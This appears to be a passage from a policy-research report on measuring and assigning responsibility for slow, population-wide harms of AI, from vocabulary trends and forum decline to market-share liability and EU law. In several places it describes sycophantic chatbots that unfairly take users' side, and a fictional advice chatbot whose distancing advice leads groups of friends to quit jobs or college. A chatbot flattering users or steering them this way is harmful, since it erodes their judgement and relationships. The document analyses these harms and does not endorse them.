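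Such trials are rare even for vaccines, according to *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*. Researchers couldn't ethically or practically make a town use chatbots for three years, but they could give free subscriptions to people in randomly chosen towns. An AI company could also switch on a new feature in some towns before others. Companies more often randomize individual users, and *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* explains why effects are harder to measure this way when users interact. If a chatbot encouraged half its users in a town to visit their neighbours, some of those neighbours would be in the other half. The visits would make both halves more trusting, so the company would underestimate the effect of the encouragement.

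### Comparing a population with its earlier trend

Researchers who can't assign treatments can project an earlier trend forward and measure how far current data differ from it. Epidemiologists did this during the COVID-19 pandemic when they estimated how many more deaths occurred than expected from previous years.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to words in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* to estimate how many biomedical researchers were using large language models (LLMs) to write. They calculated the share of abstracts containing each word in each year, using 15.1 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. For each word, they extended a line through the 2021 and 2022 shares to 2024 and compared the result with the actual 2024 share. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected.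 "Potential" appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts, which suggests that LLMs had processed at least that many.

Many abstracts that went through a language model don't contain the word "potential", so Kobak and colleagues also counted abstracts with at least one word from a list. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for a list of 291 fairly rare words and 13.4 for a separate list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights". They concluded that researchers had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year.

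Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, so they repeated the calculation for every year from 2013 to 2023. Until 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. The pandemic then produced many excess words, but nearly all of them were related to the subject being studied, such as "remdesivir". Nearly all the excess words of 2024 were stylistic, and two-thirds of these were verbs. A new disease or a fashionable topic would be unlikely to make researchers in unrelated fields start using words like "delve".

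The figure of 13.5% is a minimum, and a more recent analysis suggests that it was much too low. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that some people who use a language model would have written the same word without it. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts in their sample contained the word "these", when the earlier trend predicted 33%. The extra 17 points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise not have contained it. If authors who use language models would have chosen the word as often as other authors, the share who used one is at least:

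(observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share) = 0.17 ÷ 0.67 = 25%

The estimate is most accurate when nearly every text written or edited with a language model contains at least one word on the list. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore tried lists of different lengths and chose the one that gave the highest reliable minimum. They estimate that by December 2025, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing. In simulations where they knew the true share, their estimates were within two percentage points of it.

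### Estimating the AI-written share of a body of text

Liang and colleagues estimate AI use in a body of text. They collect human writing from before ChatGPT, have a language model generate similar text, and measure how often words appear in each. They then calculate which mixture of the two best matches the documents they are studying.

A single word can illustrate the calculation. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human abstracts, 11% of AI abstracts and 3% of this year's abstracts. The estimated AI share is (3 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 20%. This method doesn't require deciding whether any particular abstract is AI-written, which "pivotal" alone couldn't show because people use the word too. According to Kobak and colleagues, Liang and colleagues estimated that the share of papers written with help from language models in early 2024 ranged from 7% in the Nature Portfolio journals to 17% among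 computer science preprints.

The weakness of this method is that researchers have to guess how people prompt their models. If a different prompt produced "pivotal" in only 6% of AI abstracts, the same 3% would imply an AI share of 40%. Holzwarth and colleagues report a real disagreement of this size. For the same computer science abstracts, Liang and colleagues estimated an AI share of 18%, while another team, using its own AI-generated examples, estimated 35%.

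Extending a trend avoids that guess but requires another, about what would have happened without AI. Suppose the town's council received 400 complaints a month in 2021, 420 in 2022 and 500 in 2024. A line through the first two years predicts 460 for 2024, so the excess is 40. But if the pandemic had lowered the 2021 figure from a normal level of 420, the excess is 80. If complaints had already begun to rise faster for another reason, the excess due to chatbots could be zero. Repeating the calculation for earlier years, as Kobak and colleagues did, shows how large an excess appears when nothing unusual has happened.

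The expected trend becomes less reliable with every year after ChatGPT's release. People may pick up words that language models use often, which would make AI use look more common than it is. Others avoid those words so that readers won't think they used AI. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger, though they expect both to be smaller than the effect of direct AI editing. This seriously limits the study of slow harms, because researchers need the trend to hold for as long as the harm takes to develop.

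Widespread AI editing isn't necessarily harmful. In 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 72% of papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers, and 37% from countries where most are. Some of that editing presumably helped good researchers who write poor English. To find a harm, a researcher could extend the trend in a clearly bad outcome, such as the share of papers that cite nonexistent articles.

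### Finding places that AI reached less

A harm can be hard to separate from a decline that was already under way. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports that on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer questions, the number of questions with an accepted answer fell 26%, from 212,775 before ChatGPT's release to 157,187 afterwards. But the site had been shrinking since 2016, from about 110,000 posts a week to 60,000, so some of that drop would probably have happened anyway.

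In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with four forums that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT wasn't officially available. The other two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time.

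Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and by 10% on the other forums. If Stack Overflow had followed the other forums, it would have kept 90% of its posts. It kept only 70%, which is 78% of that number, so the estimated effect is a fall of 22%. This method accounts for anything that affects all the forums equally, such as a public holiday. Permanent differences in the forums' size don't matter, because the method compares changes.

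Using weekly data from January 2022 to May 2023, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT reduced posts on Stack Overflow by an average of 15% over six months. The standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 24% for that average. The effect grew as more people started using ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. When they counted only questions, the estimated fall was 10%, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

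The method works only if Stack Overflow would have followed the other forums if ChatGPT had not been released. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked whether the forums had followed similar paths before the release and allowed each forum its own trend, and their results held. They also found larger declines for widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had more training data, and this pattern makes other explanations less likely. But Stack Overflow was the only one of the five forums expected to be strongly affected, so anything else that happened to it could look like an effect of ChatGPT. If American technology companies had stopped hiring that winter, for instance, English-speaking programmers might have asked fewer questions than Russian or Chinese ones.

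Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used a different statistical method and found a similar fall of about 20% within 15 weeks. They found no effect on Reddit, which covers far more subjects, as *Beyond Code* (2025) notes. Burtch and colleagues found a sharp drop in new users' posts, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated a fall of only about 8%. The latter estimated larger falls of about 21% for people who had posted between 1 and 100 times before and about 15% for those who had posted more often. The disagreement about new users matters because a forum needs them to replace the people who leave.

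Comparing individual programmers would have suggested a much smaller effect. In a 2023 Stack Overflow survey with more than 89,000 responses, ChatGPT users were only about 2.7% less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar non-users. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues say this estimate is probably too low, because people who had left the site were less likely to answer its survey. Spillover may also have made it too low. The site's experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions, perhaps because an answer gets less attention when fewer people visit. A programmer who had never used ChatGPT might stop answering for the same reason, and a comparison of users with non-users would not capture that effect.

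The comparison forums were useful for only a short time. By mid-2023, people in Russia and China could use other language models, and the models were getting better at mathematics. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore didn't extend their estimates, although weekly posts on Stack Overflow kept falling, to about 30,000 by May 2024. Researchers studying slow harms will often have this problem, because AI may reach every comparison group before the harm is large enough to measure.

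Later researchers have studied the same sites. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) examines how unevenly Stack Overflow has declined, and *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) looks for words typical of language models across the wider Stack Exchange network. These words matter because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the remaining posts people had written with ChatGPT.

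### When a fall in questions is a harm

People may ask fewer questions on a forum because they can get answers faster from an assistant. A programmer who gets a correct answer from an assistant in ten seconds is better off than one who waits an hour for a stranger to reply. The decline would also matter little if only trivial questions had disappeared. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little sign of this, since readers' votes on posts hardly changed. But votes are a rough measure of quality, and *Beyond Code* cites evidence that questions in another online community became more complex after ChatGPT's release, so some of the easy ones may have gone elsewhere.

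The best argument that the fall is harmful is that an answer on a public forum can help thousands of people who search for it later, including people who don't use AI. When the answer is given in a private chat instead, it helps one person, and only the company keeps a record of it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also argue that AI developers could run short of new human writing to train on, and that the companies with the most users would have an advantage over new competitors.

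A researcher could test for this harm by asking programmers to solve problems with software released after the forum began to shrink. Some would use an assistant and others only a search engine. If both groups took longer than programmers used to take with new software, the loss of public answers would be a plausible cause. If the assistant gave good answers by reading the software's manual, the forum's decline might not matter much.

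### When a product arrives at different times

Researchers have a better comparison when a product reaches similar communities on different dates, because each community can serve as a control until the product arrives. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used the early spread of Facebook this way. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges one by one until it opened to the public in September 2006. Students needed a college email address to sign up, so they couldn't easily join before Facebook reached their college.

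Braghieri and colleagues found the dates when Facebook became available at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a health survey that colleges ran between 2000 and 2008. They then compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges whose access stayed the same.

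After Facebook arrived, students' mental health was 0.085 standard deviations worse. This is equivalent to a rise of about two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. Detecting an effect of that size in a simple trial would take more than 2,200 people in each group.

The survey didn't ask who had a Facebook account, so the researchers measured the effect on everyone at a college, including students who never joined. If a student felt left out because her friends now arranged parties on Facebook, her answers counted too. Researchers who pay a few people to quit can't measure that loss, because those people's friends stay on the site. Paying individuals to give up AI assistants has the same limitation.

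More selective colleges tended to get Facebook earlier, and their students already had worse mental health. That fixed difference doesn't bias the result, but a difference in mental health trends would. Braghieri and colleagues therefore tested whether trends already differed before Facebook arrived, and allowed groups of colleges to follow different linear trends. They also compared students at the same college in the same term who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, which doesn't require different colleges to follow the same trend.

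Staggered arrival can also produce a false result if the harm grows over time. Suppose a product lowers students' well-being by one point in its first year and by another in its second. College A gets it in 2004 and College B in 2005. Between 2004 and 2005, students at College B lose one point because the product has arrived, and students at College A lose their second point. A researcher who used College A as the control would see the same change at both colleges and conclude that the product did nothing. Braghieri and colleagues found that the harm grew with exposure, which could have caused this error in their study, and they checked their results with newer statistical methods designed to avoid it.

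ChatGPT opened to people in most countries at once, which makes this design harder to use. Universities have bought AI subscriptions for their students on different dates, but many of those students were already using free versions. By contrast, the first 100 colleges to get Facebook had 86 users for every 100 undergraduates by September 2005. If a subscription raised the share of students using AI only from 70% to 80%, and the harm per extra user was the same as Facebook's, the average would fall by about 0.01 SD. Detecting that would take about 160,000 students in each group, and more after allowing for the similarity of students at the same university. A new feature that few people could use beforehand, such as an assistant built into a university's own teaching software, would be a better subject.

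### Products people would pay to withdraw from everyone

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) shows why people may keep using a product that harms them and want more than a token payment to give it up. It reports experiments in which more than 1,000 American college students made choices about TikTok and Instagram with real money at stake.

The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked about a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at their university, and truthfully told them that it would go ahead if two-thirds of the university's students signed up.

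| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for quitting alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $28 | $10 |
| Average amount non-users would pay for everyone to quit | $67 | $39 |
| Share of users who would be better off if everyone quit | 64% | 48% |

The answers are consistent because the students compared using TikTok with two different alternatives. A student who quits alone misses the jokes and plans that her friends share on the app. If her friends quit too, she misses much less. Her decision to keep using TikTok therefore shows only that she prefers it to being left out, not that she is glad the app exists. Many students mentioned the fear of missing out when Bursztyn and colleagues asked why they still used an app they would rather live without.

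The researchers asked the same questions about map apps to check whether students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones. Students still valued map apps when they considered everyone losing them, so the way the questions were asked doesn't explain the results for TikTok and Instagram. Some students may have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. For Instagram, students put the chance at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were keener on getting rid of the app.

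A student who chooses for everyone also chooses for people who disagree. More than half of Instagram users would still have been worse off without it, and some may depend on it for work or to keep in touch with friends they can't meet in person. The experiment also covered only four weeks at a time, and college students may feel left out more easily than older people.

Researchers could ask similar questions about AI assistants. On a course where students compete for a fixed number of top grades, each might want £100 to give up AI for a term while the others kept it. If the same students would each pay £20 to have everyone on the course give it up, the assistant's sales would not indicate whether it made them better off. Alternatively, they might want to keep it whether or not the others did, because it explained things well, which would make it more like a map app than like TikTok.

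### A model of AI and shared knowledge

Some effects on a population depend on feedback that no existing data cover. People learn from an AI system and write down what they learned, and developers train the next version on that writing. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this feedback loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* to find out when the loop makes a society better or worse informed.

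The analysis starts from a standard model of how opinions spread, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person begins with one independent and equally reliable piece of evidence about some fact. They then repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to, until everyone agrees. The best possible answer is the simple average of all the original evidence. The learning gap is the distance between that answer and the belief they end up sharing.

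Acemoglu and colleagues then add an AI system that learns from people and that people also listen to:

- AI's next output = ρ × its present output + (1 − ρ) × a weighted average of people's present beliefs
- A person's next belief = (1 − β) × a weighted average of the beliefs of people they listen to + β × AI's present output

The number ρ is between 0 and 1, and a low ρ means that the AI system updates quickly. The number β is how much a person relies on AI, and it can differ between people. The weights in the AI system's average represent its training data, in which some groups may appear more than others.

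A small example illustrates these numbers. Two neighbourhoods have equally good evidence about how often the river floods, so each should have 50% of the influence on the final belief. People in the north give 90% of their attention to the north and 10% to the south, while people in the south give 70% to the south and 30% to the north. Without AI, the north ends up with 75% of the influence. Now suppose everyone takes 20% of their belief from AI.

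| AI's training data | North's influence with fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | North's influence with slow updating (ρ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Half from each neighbourhood | 66% | 51% |
| 90% from the north | 81% | 89% |

With balanced training data, AI helps in both cases, but it helps more when it updates slowly. A slow system keeps passing on the original evidence from both neighbourhoods, while a fast one soon learns from people who have been listening mostly to the north and repeats their beliefs. If the training data are badly skewed, slow updating is worse because the system keeps passing on the imbalance.

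Developers rarely know who listens to whom or how much each group relies on AI. The main result of Acemoglu and colleagues is that some training weights reduce the learning gap across a whole range of possible societies if the AI system updates slowly enough. If it updates too quickly, essentially no weights do this, and any choice that helps in some societies will do harm in others. Giving a minority more weight in the training data can help when the minority and majority are moderately separated, but can make things worse when they hardly talk to each other.

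They also compare one AI system for everyone with several local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic. The local systems, which could stand for a community website or a local newspaper, improve learning in every society the model covers. Replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one topic. This is another reason to worry about the decline of specialist forums, even if a general assistant answers most questions well.

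These results follow from the model's assumptions, which leave a lot out. Nobody gets new evidence after the start, so a resident of the north never sees a flood that changes her mind. The AI system has no information of its own, whereas a real assistant could look up the river authority's records. People also average what they hear without noticing that their neighbour and the assistant may be repeating the same rumour. New evidence or better judgement could shrink the learning gap, and an AI system that checked official records might close it.

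A researcher could test the prediction about local sources in towns that have lost a newspaper. The researcher would need to choose local questions in advance, such as how often the river had flooded in the past ten years, and compare residents' estimates with the official record. If the model is right, people who replaced the newspaper with a general AI assistant should make larger errors on at least some of these questions than similar people in towns that kept their newspaper.

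## Deciding who can act when no one is the culprit

Suppose the researcher finds that people in towns without a newspaper underestimate how often the river floods, and that those who rely on an AI assistant are furthest from the official record. The newspaper's owner closed it because it was losing money. The assistant answers from ten-year-old articles because nobody has written newer ones. Residents asked a sensible question and believed a plausible answer. All of them contributed to the error, but it is hard to blame any of them. The river authority did not cause the error, but it could probably correct much of it within a month by publishing its flood records in a form that assistants can find.

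Who caused a harm, who is to blame for it and who can reduce it are separate questions. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but isn't to blame for it. A company may be to blame for harm from a model it has since withdrawn, yet have no way to help the people who used it. In the flood case, an investigator who looks only for a culprit may find none and never think of the river authority.

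### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. Thompson thought the usual solutions distort responsibility. Some people blame whoever is at the top, even for things that person could not have known about or controlled. Others blame the whole organisation, so no particular person is held responsible.

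Thompson preferred to ask whether each official's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. These questions let us examine excuses one at a time. "Someone else would have done it" doesn't show that an official played no part, and "I didn't know" is a poor excuse for someone who had good reason to find out. In the town's first year of chatbot use, each company could plausibly have said it didn't know that flattering replies might affect how people get on with each other. That excuse is weaker now that a randomized trial has found that users of a sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world interactions.

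Thompson's officials worked for the same government, so an inquiry could question them all and read the files. The four chatbot companies are rivals with no common superior, and none can see the others' records.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts societal-scale risks from AI by whose actions led to them, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. An investigator answers the questions below in order and stops at the first "no".

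| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization (or state weaponization if the answer is yes) |

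A real example of diffused responsibility is the 2010 "flash crash," when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

Critch and Russell also describe a fictional advice chatbot, whose harm they class as "bigger than expected". In a six-month test, users say it helps them a great deal. More than half of people in their twenties then come to use it, and it often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. Friends who have all received this advice find leaving more acceptable, and whole groups quit their jobs or drop out of college. The test missed the problem because its participants didn't include groups of friends.

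The classification depends on what counts as "the technology". A single company is accountable for creating any one of the town's chatbots, but nobody is accountable for creating all four. An investigator therefore has to decide whether to classify one chatbot or all four together before using the table.

New evidence can also move a harm from one type to another. A company's chatbot may turn out worse than expected because it wears down trust. If the company then reads a convincing study of the damage and changes nothing, the harm becomes a case of wilful indifference. The company therefore has a reason not to commission such a study.

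### When a court cannot identify the cause

Someone who sues for an injury normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused it. Under this rule, every victim of a small shift across a population can lose. In the earlier loneliness example, AI put 1.1 million more people at risk of serious illness, but only about one in 20 of the people now at risk would have been safe without it. Each of them can show only about a 5% chance that AI made the difference, but the court requires more than 50%, so all of their claims would fail.

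American courts have relaxed the rule for a different kind of uncertainty. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued several makers of DES, a drug that doctors had given to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she couldn't show which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Under this approach, which lawyers call market-share liability, any company that couldn't prove it hadn't supplied her mother would pay a part of the damages equal to its share of the market.

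Suppose a court awards a woman $1 million for an injury from a pill that several companies made to the same formula. Three of them are still in business. They had 50%, 30% and 10% of the market, so they pay $500,000, $300,000 and $100,000. The woman doesn't receive the remaining $100,000, because the California court later decided that the surviving companies don't have to cover the missing share.

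The largest company may well have had nothing to do with this woman's injury. But if 1,000 women sue for $1 million each, its pills probably injured about 500 of them. Paying half the damages in every case costs it $500 million, the same as paying those 500 women in full.

This arithmetic works for the pills because they were identical, but chatbots differ in how often they cause harm. Suppose one chatbot handles 40% of the town's conversations about disputes and unfairly takes the user's side in 5% of them. Another handles 10% and unfairly takes the user's side in 40% of them. For every 100 of the town's conversations about disputes, the first chatbot gives two unfair replies and the second gives four. Market-share liability would charge the first chatbot's maker four times as much for half as many unfair replies. Several American courts have refused to extend the rule to asbestos because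 asbestos products varied in how dangerous they were.

Users also use more than one chatbot, so the harm to one resident may depend on what three products told her. In the DES cases, the uncertainty was about which company's pills had caused the injury, whereas in the town nobody yet knows whether the chatbots caused the fall in trust.

English courts have dealt with cases in which several defendants exposed someone to the same danger. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos dust while working for more than one employer and developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The House of Lords let them claim without proving whose dust had caused the disease, because each employer had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords divided the damages according to each employer's contribution to the risk, but Parliament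 soon made every such employer liable for the full amount in mesothelioma cases.

Dividing damages by contribution to risk would suit chatbots better than dividing them by market share, because a company would pay according to how its product behaved and how many people used it. But a court would need to know how much each product raised the risk. For asbestos, that knowledge came from decades of research on workers.

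A regulator can act without identifying any victim. Critch and Russell compare algorithms to food containing small amounts of lead. Nobody can taste the lead in one meal, and a person with poor mental health can't trace the condition to a particular grocer, but governments can still limit how much lead food contains. Scientists can measure lead in food and blood and relate both to illness. A regulator of algorithms would need similar evidence, but nobody has established how many flattering replies a month are harmful.

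### Harm that no individual can sue for

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha explains in *Beyond the Individual* (2021) why lawsuits by injured people may not be enough. She distinguishes three kinds of harm. Individual harm affects one person, and collective harm is the sum of the harms to members of a group. Societal harm affects an interest that everyone shares, such as democracy or the rule of law, and is more than the sum of harms to individuals.

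A council might use an AI system to decide appeals about housing benefit. If the system wrongly refuses a man's appeal, the harm is individual. If it wrongly refuses people with foreign names more often than others, they suffer a collective harm. If officials can no longer explain any of its decisions, residents can't check whether the council is following its own rules. This is a societal harm, and it affects even a woman whose appeal succeeded. She has no reason to sue, and if she did, a court would probably ask what she had lost.

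Smuha recommends borrowing from environmental law, which also protects a shared interest. The law could require companies to publish assessments of a system's likely effects and invite public comment. Independent bodies could monitor the effects after release. People could have a right to information and a right to go to court without proving that the system harmed them personally.

These measures would help an investigator in the town, who needs records and can't name a victim. Environmental agencies can often measure a pollutant against an agreed limit, but no such limit exists for trust between neighbours. An assessment that listed "effects on social trust" and concluded that they are uncertain would be accurate but of little use.

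Smuha's distinction is also separate from the question of whether one actor could remove a harm. The council's system damages a shared interest, but the council could fix the problem alone by replacing the system. A societal harm may therefore have a single cause and an obvious actor to fix it.

### Models and services in EU law

Two EU statutes apply the term "systemic risk" to different things. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that can spread widely through the products built on them. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks that stem from the design or functioning of the service or from "the use made of their services".

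| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A highly capable general-purpose model | A very large platform or search engine |
| Usual trigger | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | At least 45 million average monthly users in the EU |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Assess and reduce systemic risks every year, pay for an outside audit, give approved researchers access to data |
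| Likely gap | Harm from a less capable model that many people use | Harm spread over several services, each below the threshold |

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always analyse four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health. A developer could therefore analyse loneliness among its users as one of these risks, but it would have to identify that risk itself. The Code lists features that can make a risk systemic, including how quickly the harm could arrive, how far it can spread, whether it compounds and whether it is hard to reverse. A slow harm isn't excluded, but it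 lacks one of the features that would draw attention to it.

The DSA fits the town better. It covers how people use a service, and its list of systemic risks includes serious harm to mental well-being and negative effects on civic discourse. The bookkeepers' loss of skill is harder to fit into that list, since it isn't illegal content, a threat to an election or obviously a danger to anyone's health.

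The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine under EU law. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that it is the first AI chatbot with this status. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, more than three times the threshold for this status. The company has until January 2027 to comply and can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue if it breaks the rules.

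It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it answers questions both with and without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that the duties will apply to its search function, and that many questions will remain open until the Commission begins supervising it. If the duties stop at search, they may not cover a woman's forty conversations about her neighbour's dog, because ChatGPT could agree with her without searching the web. But the Commission can also investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems, as Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports, so it may look beyond search.

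OpenAI has duties under both laws, and they "do not map neatly" onto each other, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. Users could go unstudied if each team of assessors assumes the other is studying them. Having two sets of duties could also produce better evidence, since assessors would learn different things from testing the model and studying the service.

Neither law regulates several companies' products as a group. Four chatbots with 40 million EU users each would all fall below the DSA threshold, even if many people used two or three of them. The DSA requires a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks across designated services, which could reveal a pattern that no single company's assessment shows. But the report can't include a comparison of chatbots until the DSA covers more than one.

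Researchers' access to company data may matter more than the companies' own assessments. An approved researcher studying the town could ask for counts of conversations about disputes by month and region, without names or text, and compare them with the yearly survey. If only OpenAI had to answer, the researcher would still lack the other three companies' records.

### Whom experts hold responsible

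In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who was most vulnerable to 24 kinds of AI risk and who was most responsible for addressing them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

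The experts rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven groups on a scale from 1 to 5. AI users and other people affected by AI had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose AI received 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did on most. Affected people who don't necessarily use AI usually received 2 or 3 for responsibility. One expert said they lack "both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks.

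Saeri and colleagues point out that this split is normal. Passengers are vulnerable to plane crashes, and engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Binding standards and the threat of lawsuits give the people responsible for aviation safety strong reasons to act, but equivalent rules for AI are new or missing. When an AI developer spends more on safety, most of the benefit goes to other people.

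The survey's ratings combine the three questions in this section. It defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a 5 could mean that developers ought to act, that they are able to or that they contribute to the harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In the flood example, the most useful fact about the river authority is that it would score high on capability and zero on causal influence, and a single rating wouldn't show this.

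The study may also understate slow harms. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts picked their three greatest concerns, but twentieth of the 24 risks for severity. The severity scale used thresholds such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which Saeri and colleagues say are easier to imagine for attacks than for gradual social change. Most of the panel was also assigning responsibility to someone else, since 102 members said they worked at universities, 12 for governments and nine for leading AI companies.

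Agreement among experts is weak evidence about blame, because blame depends partly on values. Better data could show who is vulnerable, but no survey can settle whether a cloud provider should be held responsible for what its customers' agents do to each other. Saeri and colleagues also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share responsibility and none accepts it. They recommend keeping the main responsibility with developers and governments and treating everyone else's efforts as extra protection.

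### What each actor could do

The Singapore Consensus, which made AI's diffuse effects a research priority, also asks researchers to identify measures governments and companies could use to reduce them. It recommends field trials that begin with small groups and expand gradually, as drug trials do, and studies that include the estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI. This year it also made society's resilience one of its four main research areas, on the ground that prevention alone has not been enough. But it excludes AI policy research, so it doesn't say who should take which measures.

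The table suggests an answer for four kinds of actor.

| Actor | What it could do | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Change how its assistant behaves by default, or release a feature more slowly | A randomized comparison of two versions that measures an outcome outside the app |
| Institution that uses AI | Keep some work unaided, or change how it handles applications and complaints | Its own records from before and after, compared with those of similar institutions |
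| Regulator | Set one rule for all providers, or make them share data | Results from several providers that show why one company's change isn't enough |
| Public research body | Run yearly surveys, pay for long trials and combine companies' records | A pilot study that shows the outcome is measurable and the sample large enough |

The institution often needs the least evidence to act. A joinery firm that asks applicants to bring in a piece of work doesn't have to know which AI assistant wrote their letters, or whether AI is good for the job market. If newcomers don't get more interviews after six months, the manager can drop the rule. An accounting firm can ask its bookkeepers to reconcile one set of accounts a month without help, which gives them practice and lets the firm measure their skill.

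A regulator needs more evidence because its rules affect everyone and are harder to reverse. But a regulator can make a change worthwhile when no company could justify making it alone. Suppose the fall in trust costs the town £10 million, and the investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that the chatbots caused it. Changing a chatbot costs its company £400,000. Each of the four companies has a quarter of the users, and its chatbot causes a quarter of any harm.

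If one company acts alone and two-fifths of its users leave for more flattering rivals, it removes only 15% of the harm. The expected benefit to the town is 20% of £1.5 million, or £300,000, which is less than the cost. If all four have to change, users have no flattering rivals to leave for, and the expected benefit is 20% of £10 million, or £2 million, which is more than the total cost of £1.6 million.

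The same arithmetic shows when to do more research first. If a study lowered the investigator's estimate from 20% to 10%, the rule's expected benefit would fall to £1 million, less than its £1.6 million cost. A public research body could save the companies a lot of money by finding that the chatbots were probably harmless. It is also the most likely to keep measuring for the years that a slow harm takes to appear, because it has no product to replace or court case to close.

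Developers can also make a system's behaviour depend on how many copies of it are in use, which Critch and Russell call scope sensitivity. An assistant can suggest Central Park to one person for lunch without causing a problem, but if a million copies suggest it to a million people at the same moment, the park will be too crowded to move in. An assistant that helps with complaints could check how busy the council is and suggest talking to the neighbour first when there is a long queue. It would need information from the council, and also from rival assistants to avoid sending everyone somewhere else at once.

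### Whether such harms belong in a developer's safety work

Google DeepMind's argument that a developer is poorly placed to deal with structural risks is convenient for developers, but it also has merit. A company that tried to raise trust in the town would have to decide how much people ought to trust their neighbours, and nobody elected it to do that. If it trained its chatbot to encourage reconciliation, it might send some people back to a violent relative. A safety team responsible for every social trend its product might influence would also have less time for failures only it can fix, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon.

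Nevertheless, only developers hold the records of how people use their products and choose the default settings. A council can't find out how often a chatbot agrees with residents about their quarrels, or make it ask how the other person might see things. Developers also can't avoid choosing a default, because a chatbot has to respond somehow to a woman who is angry about a dog, and one trained only on users' approval will probably agree with her.

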